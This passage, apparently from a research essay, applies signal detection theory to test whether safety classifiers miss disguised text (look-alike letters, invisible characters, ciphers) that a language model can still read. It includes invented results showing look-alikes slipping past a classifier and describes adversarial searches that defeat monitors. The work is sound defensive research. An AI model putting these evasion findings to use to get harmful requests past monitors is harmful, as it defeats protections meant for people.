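Von Frisch's grey cards separated color from brightness. A disguise usually changes both the characters and the way the tokenizer splits them, so the tester needs controls that change one at a time. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained the Cyrillic "е", which looks like the Latin letter. The word "lowest" could then reach the model in four ways:

| | Usual split | One character per token |
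|---|---|---|
| Latin "e" | low·est | l·o·w·e·s·t |
| Cyrillic "е" | low·е·s·t | l·o·w·е·s·t |

The top row changes only how the text is split, as Zheng and colleagues did, while the right-hand column changes one letter and keeps the split fixed. If accuracy falls along the top row, the split is causing errors, but if it falls only down the right-hand column, the unfamiliar letter is causing them. Zhuo and colleagues ran most of this design with invisible characters and found that, for their larger models, the added characters hurt performance far more than the split did.

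These controls require access to the model's input tokens. Comparing ready-made models is a poor substitute because they differ in much more than their tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues dealt with this by training fourteen one-billion-parameter models with the same design, text sources and starting weights but different tokenizers. A model that reads bytes and one that uses an unusual tokenizer, TokenMonster, were the most robust to altered text, and all fourteen had trouble with decorative Unicode characters. The comparison is imperfect because each model trained on the same number of tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. But the byte model did well despite having the least text, so the amount of text can't explain its robustness.

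*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) avoids retraining by comparing strings that just made the cutoff for entering a vocabulary with strings that just missed it. Models gave significantly more probability to a string that was a single token, and the effect grew during training.

The test also needs trials without a signal. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 rated 45% of empty responses as unsafe, apparently because it was judging the user's request instead. A test with only harmful responses to harmful requests would not have exposed this, because a classifier that judges the request also gets those right. When the test uses disguised text, the trials without a signal are harmless requests in the same disguise.

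### Raising the disturbance step by step

Researchers have begun to measure thresholds in models that accept images. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), a model compares two patches of visual noise with contrasts of 0.28 − Δ/2 and 0.28 + Δ/2, so the experimenter can make the choice as hard as necessary by shrinking Δ. The model's probabilities for the two possible answers are more informative than its answer alone because they show how strongly it favors one. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) has models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations in tasks borrowed from human psychophysics.

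Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, distorted images in small steps and asked models whether they could see a difference from the original. Models sometimes detect a distortion at one level and miss it at the next, so the researchers counted a level as the threshold only if the model also detected the distortion at the following two. In a pilot test with contrast, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reported a difference in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the level. The 72-billion-parameter version never reported one in more than 20% of cases. The small model may have been more sensitive, or it may just have been biased toward saying yes. Its answers to pairs of identical images would help distinguish these explanations.

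With text, a tester can vary the share of letters that a disguise replaces. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses three levels of typing errors and has people check that the text is still readable and keeps its meaning. That check is essential because a model's failure on text that no person can read isn't evidence of a blind spot.

Zhuo and colleagues' math scores for Qwen3-30B show what a threshold for text might look like. The table lists the scores by the number of invisible characters added after each character. The last column, newly calculated from these scores, estimates by linear interpolation how many added characters would halve the score on clean text.

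| Condition | None | One | Two | Three | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0.9 |
| Reasoning on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
| Reasoning off, with a worked example of cleaning the text | 94.1% | 78.8% | 20.8% | 8.5% | 1.5 |

(The clean-text score in the last row is the one from the first row.)

A single worked example in the prompt raised the threshold more than reasoning did. This suggests that the model already had the ability to remove much of the noise but often failed to use it. However, the steps are too coarse to give a precise threshold. Adding a character after every tenth letter, then every fifth, and so on, would be better.

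A threshold also applies only to the conditions of the test. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem, accuracy on clean text hardly changed (93.2%), but accuracy with one added character fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. A threshold measured on short prompts would badly overestimate how well this model handles added characters in long ones.

### Comparing the model with its monitors

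The last step is to give every component the same inputs and look for types of input that the model can read but a monitor can't. These correspond to a private channel between two animals that a predator can't detect, except that the monitor, which is in the predator's position here, is meant to protect people.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares four filters for training data with three safety classifiers in this way. All four filters passed 257,210 of the test sentences, but each classifier rated between 3,921 and 10,800 of these as unsafe. Not all of these disagreements are blind spots. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe ratings concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. Most of the unsafe ratings from another classifier, MD-Judge, were for toxic or demeaning content, which three of the filters do target, so those 2,948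 sentences are much better candidates for blind spots. A tester can avoid most of this confusion by starting with plain text. If a monitor doesn't flag a topic even in plain text, the disguise does not explain why it misses a disguised version.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to interpret such a comparison. A company wants to block requests for help making explosives. A tester collects 1,000 such requests and 1,000 harmless ones on related subjects, such as fireworks and mining, and writes each in five forms. The tester asks the model whether each request is about making explosives, which tests whether the model can read the request, not whether it would refuse. The classifier flags each request or lets it through.

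| Form of the text | Model: hits | Model: false alarms | Model: d′ | Classifier: hits | Classifier: false alarms | Classifier: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 5% | 3.3 | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Typos | 94% | 5% | 3.2 | 70% | 1% | 2.9 |
| Look-alike letters | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 30% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Invisible characters | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 95% | 90% | 0.4 |
| Rare cipher | 10% | 10% | 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |

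With this many requests, sampling error in each d′ is no more than about 0.25 either way.

Look-alike letters are the most obvious danger because the model reads them almost as well as plain text, while the classifier misses 70% of the harmful requests that use them. To choose a fix, the tester can give the classifier the plain requests split into pieces as small as those the look-alikes produce. If d′ stays near 2.9, the split isn't the problem, and replacing the look-alikes with Latin letters should help. If d′ drops to about 1, training the classifier on varied splits is more promising.

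The classifier could barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones when they contained invisible characters. It caught 95% of the harmful requests, its highest hit rate, but also flagged 90% of the harmless ones. The company should delete invisible characters before classification, except those that languages such as Persian need.

Typos make the classifier more cautious without making it less sensitive. Hits fall from 90% to 70%, but false alarms also fall and d′ stays the same. If the company lowered the threshold for text with many typos until false alarms were back at 5%, hits should rise to about 89% without new training.

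Neither component can read the cipher, so it is the least urgent problem for now.

The diagnosis for typos depends on an assumption behind d′, that the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the equivalent assumption on three language models, using the probabilities they gave to their own answers to factual questions. It failed in all 42 conditions. Signal detection theory has a corrected measure for such cases:

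dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) · (z(hit rate) − s · z(false-alarm rate)),

where s is the spread of scores for harmless requests divided by the spread for harmful ones. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. For the two instruction-tuned models, Cacioli's estimates of this ratio were mostly around 0.6. If the classifier in the example had the same ratio, dₐ would be 2.8 for plain text and 2.3 for typos, so typos would have reduced its sensitivity after all. A tester can estimate s by recording hits and false alarms at several thresholds instead of one.

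Cacioli also found that raising the temperature changed the measured sensitivity as well as the criterion, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. To make a model more or less cautious, it is better to keep the temperature fixed and move the threshold for flagging.

### What software testing already covers

Software engineers could object that they already do much of this. In differential testing, they give several programs the same input and investigate any disagreement, which is most of step 6. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) describes metamorphic testing, in which they change an input by a fixed rule and check that the outputs have the expected relationship. For example, a toxic message should still count as toxic after a change in spelling. These tests don't require hand-labeled inputs, and *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that runs them on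 language models automatically.

These methods find many errors. In *MTTM*, Wenxuan Wang and colleagues (2023) altered toxic messages to test commercial moderation software from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and found error rates of up to 83.9%, 51% and 82.5%, respectively. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogs 191 rules from earlier work and applies 36 of them in 561,297 tests. A major problem was false positives, where a test reports an error although the model behaved correctly. Language is ambiguous, so a change meant to preserve the meaning sometimes alters it.

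The objection is largely right about steps 4 and 6, and testers should use the existing tools for them. Biology mainly adds ways to interpret the failures. A classifier that flagged every message would make no errors on altered toxic messages, but its false-alarm rate would immediately reveal the problem. Thresholds show how much disturbance a component can tolerate, and the controls in step 4 help show whether a repair should change the tokenizer, the training or the instructions.

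### Where a tokenizer differs from an eye

The plan needs only a system that receives inputs and responds to them, so it isn't affected by the more basic objection that text input isn't a sense at all. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) treats whether text input is a sense for language models as an open question.

The practical differences matter more, and some make the tester's job easier. A biologist has to estimate the noise in a spider's receptors from measurements on honeybees, but anyone with a tokenizer's files can work out exactly how it will split any text. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore more reliable for models than for animals. If a company keeps its tokenizer secret, outsiders lose this advantage and have to rely on the model's behavior, as biologists do with animals, perhaps with help from token counts on a bill or an open model with the same vocabulary.

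Two other differences make models harder to test than animals. A biologist can show an animal the same stimulus a hundred times and learn from how its responses vary, but a model at temperature 0 will nearly always repeat itself, so the tester needs many different texts instead. The effects of a disturbance may also be uneven. A slightly brighter light changes a receptor's signal slightly, while one extra letter can change how the tokenizer splits a whole word. Performance could then fall, recover and fall again as the disturbance grows, so a single threshold would be misleading.

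Testers also rely on their own senses to judge which pairs seem worth testing. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that a language model can't perceive what the letter "c" looks like, though it can learn a description. People readily think to test look-alike letters because they read by shape. They can more easily overlook texts that look nothing alike but have similar tokens, so testers should use the tokenizer to generate test pairs as well as choosing pairs by eye.

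### Attackers and new releases

Random samples reveal little about an attacker who searches for rare failures. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 random inputs, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That may be good enough for ordinary users, but an attacker needs only one input that works. In Steger and colleagues' experiments, splits chosen to cause errors did far more damage than random ones. Leong found that standard jailbreak templates got past safety classifiers only 1% of the time, but a search guided by a classifier's internal calculations could defeat it.

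The plan therefore needs a separate search for the worst case. One approach, suggested by Feather and colleagues' method, is to adjust a text so that the monitor's score falls while the model's hidden states stay the same. Text changes in discrete steps, so the search would have to try replacements one at a time, as Leong's attack did. The tester should report the result separately from d′, which describes average performance. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that a monitor is safe, because a different search might still succeed.

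The results also go out of date. A new model may have a different tokenizer, and even the same model can read more disguises when it has more tokens for reasoning. The company should therefore run the comparison with the settings it actually uses and repeat it when those settings change. The checks in steps 1 and 2 take few resources, so they can run for every release. Between releases, a program can monitor the classifier's scores for changes. Leong's version detected 86.8% of simulated changes in the input, after an average of about 40 inputs. But on more varied traffic, its false-alarm rate rose to 5.4 times the usual level unless it was recalibrated on similar traffic.

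A company that can't repeat every test should start with the disguises that neither component could read, such as the cipher in the example. If a new model learns to read the cipher and the classifier stays the same, a harmless gap becomes dangerous.
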